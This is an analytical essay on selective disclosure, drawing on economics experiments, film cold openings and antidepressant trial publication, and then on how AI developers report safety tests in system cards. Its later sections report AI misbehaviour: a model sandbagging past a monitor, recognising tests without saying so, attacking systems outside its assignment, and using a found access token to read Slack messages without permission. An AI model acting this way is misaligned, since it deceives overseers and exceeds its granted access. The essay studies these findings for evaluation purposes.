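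Deliberate padding is a more serious problem. A developer could spend as much as a thorough search costs on one with a detection power of only 20%, then present the receipts as proof of thoroughness. If outsiders believed this and still took silence to mean a 30% chance of a hazard, the developer would earn 0.92V on average instead of 0.90V. If outsiders knew about the spending in advance, and so took silence to mean a 100% chance, it would earn 0.89V instead of 0.80V. The gain from padding is about four times as large in the second case because the developer has more to lose from finding a hazard. And if the computing billed as safety work also improved the product, padding would cost less than an honest search.

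Outsiders who suspect that some searches are padded will trust the receipts less. If they think a third of the searches with receipts are padded, a clean result leaves the probability of a hazard at about 10% instead of 7%. If they think half are padded, the probability is 12%, the same as without receipts.

Outsiders can learn more from low spending than from high spending. A trial with ten participants can't reliably detect a modest effect, while a trial with a thousand may still have used the wrong tasks. Proof of cost is most useful when outsiders know how more effort changes the chance of detecting an effect. They can calculate this for a human trial, but they have no comparable formula for hours of prompting or extra training.

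Regulators could also ask whether the spending was necessary. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), the article that Irregular summarises, proposes that regulators require an evaluation only if it is informative about the risk, nothing less burdensome would work equally well, and the information justifies the cost. A needlessly expensive test would fail the second condition, but only an expert who knew of the cheaper alternative could tell.

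## What have experiments and other industries shown about silence?

The calculations so far mostly assume that outsiders draw the right conclusion when a developer says nothing. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratory experiments with students and by studying how shoppers, diners and filmgoers behave. Medical researchers have compared the drug trials that companies ran with the ones they published. Sellers mostly behave as the theory predicts, showing good results more often than bad ones, but their audiences are less suspicious of silence than they should be.

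### Guessing a hidden number

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) turned the unraveling argument into a simple game. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the other player, the receiver, or show nothing, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher shows it, and receivers guess 1 whenever they see nothing.

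In practice, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers guessed too high after silence. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected. On average, senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately, and their predictions closely matched how much they withheld, so they were responding sensibly to receivers who guessed too high.

A little leniency from receivers is enough to stop the unraveling. If receivers guess 2.5 after silence, senders with a 1 or a 2 do better by showing nothing. The average among silent senders is then 1.5, so receivers guess a full point too high, and a sender with a 2 has no reason to reveal the number.

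The error shrank when receivers were told the true number after each guess. They became more sceptical of silence, so senders had less to gain from hiding the number. Many receivers who didn't get this feedback never corrected the error.

### Choosing which results to show

Jin and colleagues' senders had only one fact to show or hide, but Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, let senders choose from several pieces of evidence. Their 414 students, from Columbia and New York University, played a game with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. Each ball in it carried a letter from A to D, and As made up 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% in a yellow one. The sender knew the urn's colour, saw several balls drawn at random and could show the receiver a limited number of them. The receiver then estimated how likely the urn was to be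 red, and the sender earned more for a higher estimate.

The researchers varied how many balls the sender drew and how many the sender could show. The receiver always knew both numbers. In the table, an A counts as 4 and a D as 1, and a space left blank counts as a D. The last column gives the correlation between the receiver's answer and the true colour if both players follow the theory.

| Balls drawn | Balls the sender may show | Share of spaces used | Average grade shown (predicted) | Predicted correlation |
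|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 2.31 (2.57) | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 3.63 (3.83) | 0.45 |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 3.61 (4.00) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 2.27 (2.52) | 0.70 |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 3.24 (3.52) | 0.85 |
| 50 | 3 | 97% | 3.54 (3.98) | 0.24 |

When senders had only enough balls to fill the spaces, they hid about a third of them. Senders with 10 or 50 balls left almost no spaces empty, because they could fill them with good balls. For them, a rule requiring every space to be filled would have made little difference.

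Giving the sender some choice over which balls to show can even help the receiver. A sender with ten balls from a red urn can show three As 90% of the time, compared with 7% for a yellow urn, so three As are strong evidence of red. With 50 balls, a sender with a yellow urn can show three As 89% of the time, so three As are very weak evidence of red.

Receivers became more sceptical when the sender had more results to choose from, but not sceptical enough, and their answers were too high in all six versions of the game. Their mistakes were about the same size whether the sender had hidden bad balls or picked out good ones. Picking was far more common, so it caused more error overall. The receivers also knew exactly how many results the sender had, which readers of a system card usually don't know.

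The senders' messages were more informative to receivers than the theory predicts, especially with 50 balls, because a minority of senders refused to show their best balls when the urn was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception averse, since they apparently disliked misleading people.

A sender can also select evidence in advance by choosing where to run a test. In *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019), 18 pairs of people in Montreal played a researcher and an evaluator. A project consisted of two bins of 50 balls, and each bin was equally likely to be all red or all blue. Each red ball was worth one point, and blue balls were worth nothing. The researcher picked one bin for both players to look into, and the evaluator then either accepted the project or kept a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points.

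If the researcher picks a bin blindly and it is red, the project is worth 75 points on average. In the second half of the experiment, the researcher secretly saw the colour of one bin before picking. His best plan is to pick that bin if it is red and the other one if it is blue, and researchers did so 84% of the time. If he always follows this plan, a project with a red bin is worth only 67 points on average, so an evaluator who can take a sure 70 points instead should refuse it.

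Evaluators with a guaranteed 70 accepted 51% of projects with a red bin when the researcher picked blindly and 46% when he had looked first, a difference that was not statistically significant. Another 18 evaluators played against a computer that always followed the plan. Their acceptance rate fell from 65% to 46%, which was statistically significant, though the theory predicts a fall to zero. Evaluators seem to discount selected evidence more when they know how the other side selected it.

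Researchers gained from looking first when the evaluator had a sure 40 or 70, although in theory it should have hurt them at 70. Degan and colleagues cite a real case, an American energy-saving programme. The company running it chose the first ten sites for its trials, and the results there substantially overstated the programme's average effect at the next 101 sites.

Receivers also struggle to connect what a sender shows with what it leaves out. In the *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* experiment, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more bad news because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they disclosed only one, but receivers did not become more suspicious.

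### Films that critics don't see

Laboratory games are short and played for small stakes, but filmgoers, who spend their own money and have years of practice, seem to make a similar mistake. Studios usually show a film to critics before its release. Sometimes they don't, which the industry calls a cold opening. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) covers all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld about one in ten of them from critics.

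Critics later gave those films an average of 30 out of 100, and none scored as high as 67. If audiences had inferred from the missing reviews that the films were bad, cold-opened films should have earned no more than equally bad films reviewed before release. In an earlier article, *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), the same economists estimated that the cold-opened films earned 10% to 30% more. When they compared films that studios were about equally likely to withhold from critics, the difference rose to between 35% and 55%. People who saw the cold-opened films also rated them about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than comparable reviewed films, as if they had expected something better.

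Brown and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that withholding a film raises its revenue, because studios might choose to withhold films with misleadingly good trailers. The data give some evidence against that explanation, since heavy advertising went with lower revenue for withheld films. The effect was also weaker in Mexico, where films usually opened after the American reviews were out. But the difference was not statistically significant for 2000 to 2005, when studios withheld only 43 of the 778 films in the main analysis. It was clear only in 2006 to 2009, when they withheld 93 of 525. The economists suspect that studios were quicker to learn how lenient audiences were than audiences were to become suspicious.

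They explain the leniency with a model in which people take only a few steps of the unraveling argument. A filmgoer who takes no steps assumes an unreviewed film is average, or 50 out of 100. One who takes one step realises studios hide the films below 50, and so expects an unreviewed film to score 25. This model fitted the data better than one in which everybody reasons to the end.

The economists also acknowledge that many filmgoers may not know that critics haven't seen a film. People who don't notice that a review is missing can't infer anything from its absence, however well they reason strategically. Readers of a system card have the same problem if they don't know which tests it should report.

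### When disclosure became compulsory

If companies stay silent to hide bad news, a law requiring disclosure should expose it. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings in New York supermarkets before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in 1994. Before the law, every low-fat dressing already carried a label, as unraveling predicts for the best products, while most of the fattier ones did not. But the unlabelled dressings varied considerably in fat content, and once they all had labels, the fattiest lost significant market share. Shoppers had evidently not been assuming that a dressing without a label was among the fattiest.

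Restaurant hygiene is the better-known case, but its evidence is weaker. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores then rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Farina and colleagues cite the article as field evidence that restaurants had been concealing too much. However, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho and colleagues, 2019) showed that the fall in admissions could not be credited to the cards. A large salmonella outbreak had raised illness across Southern California before the cards, and admissions later fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

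Restaurants sometimes stay silent about good inspection results as well as bad ones. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2018) reports that when Maricopa County in Arizona made its grades voluntary in 2011, only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with poor results were generally less likely to post them, but among those with an A, the cleanest posted less often than the rest. The economists suggest that the best restaurants felt secure enough not to bother. For the same reason, a highly trusted AI developer might publish less than a newcomer that has yet to earn trust.

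### The antidepressant trials

Food labels and hygiene grades are cheap to produce. Clinical trials are more like serious safety investigations, because they are expensive and can fail. Outsiders can also check what happened to them, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared FDA records of 74 trials, covering 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients, with what medical journals had published.

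| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if favourable | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Unfavourable or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared favourable. The FDA judged 51% of all the trials, published and unpublished, to be favourable. The published results overstated the drugs' effect by 32% on average, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

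Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 were unfavourable or questionable, so anyone who knew that a trial had taken place and could find no publication should have been about 96% sure that it had gone badly. Few doctors could draw that conclusion from silence because they didn't know that the trial existed. The 11 trials published as if they were favourable made up nearly a quarter of the apparent successes, and counting missing trials would not have exposed them.

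These trials tested whether a drug worked, whereas a safety investigation looks for hazards. A drug trial that is too small will probably miss a real benefit, which hurts the company that paid for it, but a weak safety investigation spares the developer bad news. Drug companies therefore have an incentive to run strong efficacy trials, and AI developers lack that incentive for their safety tests. Even if selective publication among AI developers were no worse than in Turner's data, their clean results would be less reliable.

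### What registration changed

A public register lets outsiders see that a clinical trial exists before anyone knows its result. The US government opened one such register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered at the start. A 2007 law required the results of many trials to be posted on the register, generally within a year of finishing.

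Reporting has improved since then. In 2022, Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The companies had published all 15 favourable trials. They had also published 7 of the 15 unfavourable ones without making the results look better, compared with only 3 of 36 in the older group. The newer group is small, and other things besides registration changed between the two periods.

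Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers in the later trials had to name their main outcome in advance, so they could no longer pick whichever measure came out best. Better standard treatment may also have made new benefits harder to find.

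DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were legally due. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The FDA could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined any. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals did, which suggests that many results are missing because of a shortage of staff or attention rather than an attempt to hide something. That makes a missing result weaker evidence of bad news than it was in Turner's sample.

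A disclosure rule can still uncover a hazard when compliance elsewhere is patchy. In 2004 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit over its handling of trials of an antidepressant in children, and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. In *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes*, Nissen and Wolski (2007) combined those summaries with other trials and found that patients taking rosiglitazone, the company's diabetes drug, had 43% higher odds of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). The FDA restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after experts had re-examined a large trial. The posted summaries gave reasonable cause for concern, but later evidence did not clearly confirm the risk.

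### Are expert readers more sceptical?

An audience's leniency affects whether developers investigate as well as what they publish. In the running example, if outsiders expect every developer to investigate and they treat silence as proof of a hazard, investigating is worth 0.80V to a developer, where V is the value of complete trust. If half of the audience instead reads nothing into silence, a silent developer still earns 0.40V and investigating is worth only 0.46V, so an investigation costing 0.50V would no longer be worthwhile.

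Regulators and specialists who read safety reports for a living have more at stake than students and filmgoers, know which tests to expect, and can compare one developer's report with another's. Some evidence suggests that professionals discount claims from interested parties. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American doctors, 269 of whom responded. When the summary named a drug company as the funder, the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half those for a government-funded trial. But the doctors applied this discount to rigorous and sloppy trials alike, so it reflected a general distrust of companies rather than a judgement about the evidence.

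Journal editors have often not used the means they had to catch selective reporting. Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had registered. In 58 trials, the article left out registered outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

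Companies that face professional investors also often stay silent. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) cites a sample of American companies from 2004 to 2015 in which managers issued annual forecasts only 54% of the time. A manager may have no forecast or may not want to help competitors, so this silence does not necessarily mean that investors are naive. But measures of how much a company would lose to competitors by publishing do not consistently predict whether it publishes.

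Experts would probably notice a missing test more often than filmgoers notice a missing review, but it is less clear that they would draw the right conclusion. The students in Jin and colleagues' experiment learned to distrust silence by repeatedly finding out what had been withheld. Readers of AI safety reports rarely find that out, because a hazard that a developer missed or concealed may not become apparent for years.

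The law required companies to give the FDA the results of all 74 antidepressant trials, so its reviewers did not have to infer anything from missing results. Doctors with similar training had only the 51 trials that were published in journals. An AI regulator that can demand every result would not have to guess at what is missing either, but even the most expert reader of a system card sees only what the developer published.

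## What do AI developers report about their safety tests?

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a leading AI model and published its system card the same day. Readers can learn from the cards which danger levels each company thinks its model has reached, and often the model's test scores. They will find it harder to judge how likely the tests were to detect a danger if one existed. Most other developers publish less.

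### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covers three kinds of hazardous capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High level and a more serious Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI research. OpenAI also published the main findings in a short *Safety overview* (2026).

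OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Its main evidence is four sets of questions about laboratory problems. The threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile on three of them, and the score the experts' most common answers would get on the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
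|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so a raw score can make a model look less capable than it is. Astra's tacit-knowledge scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. The raw score is below the threshold but the score adjusted for refusals is above it, so anyone who saw only the raw score would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Leaving out the refused questions, as the non-profit SecureBio does in its own tests, would give 86%, also above the threshold.

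To reach Critical in biology, a model would have to help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering itself. OpenAI had Astra predict the results of real experiments, many of them unpublished, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. On a test involving bat coronaviruses, its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. On another, about the shells of viruses used in gene therapy, it scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. For the three newest tests, OpenAI acknowledged that setting a threshold was difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also ran those three tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests. That version scored higher than the ordinary one on two tests and lower on the third.

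In a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, without suggesting how. Astra had web access and could use up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It broke the operating system's security within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the names of the products and the details of the attacks because the flaws might not have been fixed yet.

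The outside testing firm, Irregular, found less capability than OpenAI did. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If OpenAI had relied on these tests alone, it might have placed Astra below Critical. The targets, the tools or the time allowed could explain the different results.

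Tests can also exaggerate a danger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known software flaws, but OpenAI thinks some of them may have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

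OpenAI briefly describes its general approach to elicitation. It tried different prompts and software tools "where relevant" and regards the results as a lower bound on Astra's capabilities, because extra training or longer runs might bring out more. A lower bound is enough to show that Astra crossed the cybersecurity threshold, but it gives weaker support for the conclusions that Astra is not Critical in biology and not High in AI research.

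### Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 applies the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern new ones.

The system card for Opus 5.5 places the model below CB-2 largely by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that Anthropic had also placed below CB-2. Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against the earlier model. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before, expressed some uncertainty about that model's placement. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too, so the two cards are not independent clean results.

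In cybersecurity, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every evaluation that Anthropic reports in the card. Anthropic saw "no indication" that the model could develop new methods of attack. This is more reassuring if the company looked hard for such signs.

For AI research, Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development. Its internal measures showed no doubling, and it considers the model far from able to replace its researchers. It says outside testing was consistent with this, although METR (2026), which did some of that testing, did not try to check whether Anthropic had met any particular threshold.

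Anthropic also rates the risk of a catastrophe caused by a model acting against its developers' wishes as "low", and refers readers to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for the reasons. The report breaks the argument into numbered claims, each with a rough likelihood. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive faults of this kind that nobody has noticed. It supports this claim with four separate arguments, including ones based on its experience with earlier models and on its latest tests. From each argument, it concludes only that such faults are "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

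Four modest arguments can together justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. One possible shared reason, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That could undermine both the latest tests and the company's favourable experience with earlier models.

Both companies also published some unflattering results. With the usual safeguards switched off, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users of its agent tools less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less reliably than its predecessor's did. Developers may volunteer bad news to seem honest, or because they can describe a safeguard in the same document. Since both companies publish some bad results, readers can't assume that every withheld result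 is bad, but the companies may still be withholding other bad results.

### How much the rest of the industry publishes

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to the effects of their products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the indicators, the addition of new companies, and several companies not submitting their own reports. But most of the companies scored in both editions also lost points. Meta lost 29, about half its earlier score, and OpenAI lost 14.

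The middle group, which averaged 36, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. xAI, the developer of Grok, tied for the lowest score, 14. IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently be far more open than its rivals and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other companies.

The index measures openness in general, so a high score doesn't mean a company tests well for dangers. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish some safety test results but explain too little about their methods for others to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. OpenAI's later admission about ExploitBench shows why such disclosure matters.

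Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If customers and investors punish only the most secretive companies, unraveling stops early, because a company outside that group gains nothing by disclosing more.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the chemical and biological tests in three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of what a reader needs to know to interpret a test. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, settled their differences with the third author, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

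| Model | Criteria at least partly met on its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one company on some test, so each company could have improved by copying the others. No company met the remaining seven. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies with good reporting, so the average developer presumably did worse.

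Small omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on six tests, which sounds unremarkable. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, which Google had left out. The model beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although on one of them the experts took a harder version.

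In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked one right answer. When SecureBio ran the test in the form it recommends, where the model has to find all the right answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version didn't show this improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI used the harder version for Astra and, in line with STREAM, reported the number of questions and the experts' scores for each of the four tests in the table above.

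In 2025, several important models came out before their reports did. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published only a short card in April. The report that Reed and colleagues studied dates from 27 June. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, explaining that the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Outsiders could not tell from these gaps whether the companies had bad news, had not finished their tests or had not written them up. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem with their September 2026 releases, but SemiAnalysis's count showed that most Chinese models still come out with no safety report.

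Raters have also graded companies' safety frameworks, but a company can score well for its promises without reporting much about the tests it ran on a particular model.

### Do the results support the conclusions?

Critics of system cards often accept the scores but dispute what developers conclude from them. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) questioned Anthropic's reasons for considering that model, released in July 2026, weaker in biology than its larger models. Anthropic had noted that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and overcomplicated tasks. Mowshowitz thought a skilled user could correct both faults. If so, Anthropic measured how the model performs with ordinary instructions, not the most it could do.

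He also objected that Opus 5 had reached the top of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company had to rely on its staff's impressions. These impressions may well be accurate, since the staff work with the model every day. But outsiders can't check them, and a company under pressure to release a model has a reason to interpret them favourably.

Developers can also change the threshold. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* criticised a new definition of CB-2. Previously, a model qualified if it could significantly help people develop new weapons. Under the new definition, it must be able to replace scarce human experts, which is harder. Anthropic called this a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. The card for Opus 5.5 uses the new standard, and Anthropic argues that the model's weaknesses limit its ability to substitute for such experts. A reader who compared only the conclusions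 of successive cards could miss that the threshold had changed. However, Anthropic lists the new thresholds for weapons and for AI research near the start of its August risk report.

In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi criticized OpenAI for not explaining exactly what one of its safety tests measured, and argued that an earlier model's score of 99.8% was too high for a realistic test. OpenAI has since retired some tests that had become too easy. For Astra, it dropped two cybersecurity tests for that reason and replaced two biology tests that had other flaws.

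In one of those biology tests, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI found from transcripts that some versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test software, which contained the words "single_true", that only one answer was right. The final Astra scored 0%, although picking a candidate at random should succeed about a fifth of the time. A score that far below chance is hard to interpret as a measure of the model's knowledge of biology. OpenAI published the score and explained why it was retiring the test, which is more useful to other testers than dropping the test without comment.

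A model may also score low because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to do badly on a test, could do so without being caught by a monitor designed to detect this. OpenAI has mostly seen such evasion when it asked for it, so the finding doesn't show that Astra held back in the biology tests, but it makes a low score somewhat less reassuring. Developers usually check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, which gives only a minimum estimate of how often it does. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 could often tell a test from real use without mentioning it.

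Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the card to emphasise that a test without failures doesn't prove a model reliable. The card contains an example. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a system outside its assignment in 55% of runs, and Astra never did. But in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

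On 22 September, OpenAI also corrected some of Astra's scores on a health test because it had set the test up wrongly. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep public lists of changes, which let readers see such errors. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic said it had broadened its tests of the model's behaviour to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, but that the tests still had limits.

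### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

If a developer cannot tell whether its model has crossed a threshold, it can say that it cannot rule out the danger and apply the safeguards that a dangerous model would need. OpenAI did this for Astra in biology. Three of the four question tests suggested that the model had reached the High level, but answering questions is not the same as doing laboratory work. OpenAI therefore classed Astra as High as a precaution and said that further human trials might change the classification.

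The precautionary label means that a developer stopped an investigation early. What it implies about the hazard depends on why the developer applied it. Suppose 20 of 100 systems have the hazard, and an initial screening test flags 18 of those 20 but also 24 of the 80 harmless ones. If developers label all 42 flagged systems, a labeled system has a 43% chance of having the hazard, which is about double the original 20% but still below 50%. An unlabeled system has about a 3% chance.

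If a developer applies the label to every new model because the previous one had it, readers learn nothing new from it. This practice seems common. According to thezvi, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having passed every threshold it treated earlier models as passing. Readers can learn more when a company applies a label for the first time or removes one.

The label also gives the developer less reason to finish the investigation. Suppose it would lift the extra safeguards only if the probability of a hazard fell below 10%. If a thorough search with the running example's 70% detection power found nothing, the probability would fall from 43% to 18%, so the safeguards would stay whether or not the search found the hazard. The developer would need a detection power of about 85% before a clean result could lead it to lift them. So it may reasonably spend its money on safeguards instead, in which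 case the public is better protected but never learns whether the hazard was real.

A developer that has confirmed a danger could keep writing "we can't rule it out", which sounds better than "we found it", and readers would have no way to tell. OpenAI did not do this with Astra's hacking skills. It first determined that the model might reach Critical and tightened its internal controls, then stated in the card that the model had reached that level.

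A company that is cautious about a lower capability level may not be equally cautious about a higher one. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology because it couldn't show that the model was safe. But it concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical because the model missed four thresholds, even though OpenAI had called the results a lower bound and was unsure where three of those thresholds should be. Anthropic likewise treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but requires stronger evidence before it will treat a model as CB-2. This may be sensible, because safeguards for the higher level would cost more, which would make a false alarm more expensive.

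### Models that stay inside the company

Companies publish system cards when they release models, so a model that a company uses only for its own work may not have one. Such a model can still be dangerous, because it may have access to the company's code and computers and may act without the safeguards that customers' versions have. As with the unpublished antidepressant trials, outsiders also can't notice that a report is missing if they don't know the model exists.

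OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Astra even before release. In the card, the company describes encrypting the model's files, monitoring all work in which it used software tools, and testing its behaviour before employees could use it. OpenAI first allowed only restricted use, and it paused work that did not meet the new rules.

OpenAI also published an unusual estimate of how Astra would behave as an employee's assistant. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and simulated what Astra would do next. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one case, someone had asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret access token and, without asking permission, used it to read Slack messages.

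The possibility of a test came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and this difference might explain some of Astra's better behaviour. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had mentioned the possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The simulation also looked fairly realistic. When a model was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI warns that the result is a better guide to Astra's behaviour inside the company than outside it.

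Anthropic's August risk report, which is not tied to a single release, has a section on unreleased models and another on how Anthropic reviews a model before its own staff can use it. The main analysis seems to focus on two models, Mythos 5 and one identified only as "Model 2". For some of the faults it considers, Anthropic thinks its own use of its models is more likely to lead to a catastrophe than customers' use. If that is right, a system card written for customers leaves out the more important setting. Periodic reports like this one can fill part of the gap, and some new laws require developers to disclose more about internal use. However, Anthropic may redact parts of its report before publication.

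### When the deployed model differs from the tested one

Customers often use a system that differs from the one in the tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks meant for Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. The card's cybersecurity scores therefore overstate what an ordinary customer can get from the system. They are a better guide to what someone could do after stealing a copy of the model or getting past the safeguards. Anthropic also plans to give more security professionals broader access to Opus 5.5.

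A reader needs to know which safeguards were on during each test. OpenAI ran many of its tests of harmful requests without the additional safeguards that customers encounter. SecureBio tested several versions of Astra, including a helpful-only one. In both cases, the aim was to measure the model without safeguards hiding its abilities or faults. If a developer tested only the protected version, a clean result might show that the safeguards worked during the test but reveal little about the underlying model.

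The deployed system can also be more capable than the tested one, because it may have better tools, more time or more computing power. thezvi pointed out in his post on GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had tested the more powerful Pro version separately in only some cases. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card about dots, which are always-on agents that run on Astra. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first attack on a browser, so a one-hour test could have missed it, and dots can run for much longer than 29 hours.

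Safeguards also change after release. Anthropic revised the card for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, because requests for help with developing advanced AI models now went to an Opus model instead of triggering the previous safeguard. The original card no longer described the product accurately, even though the tests of the underlying model were the same.

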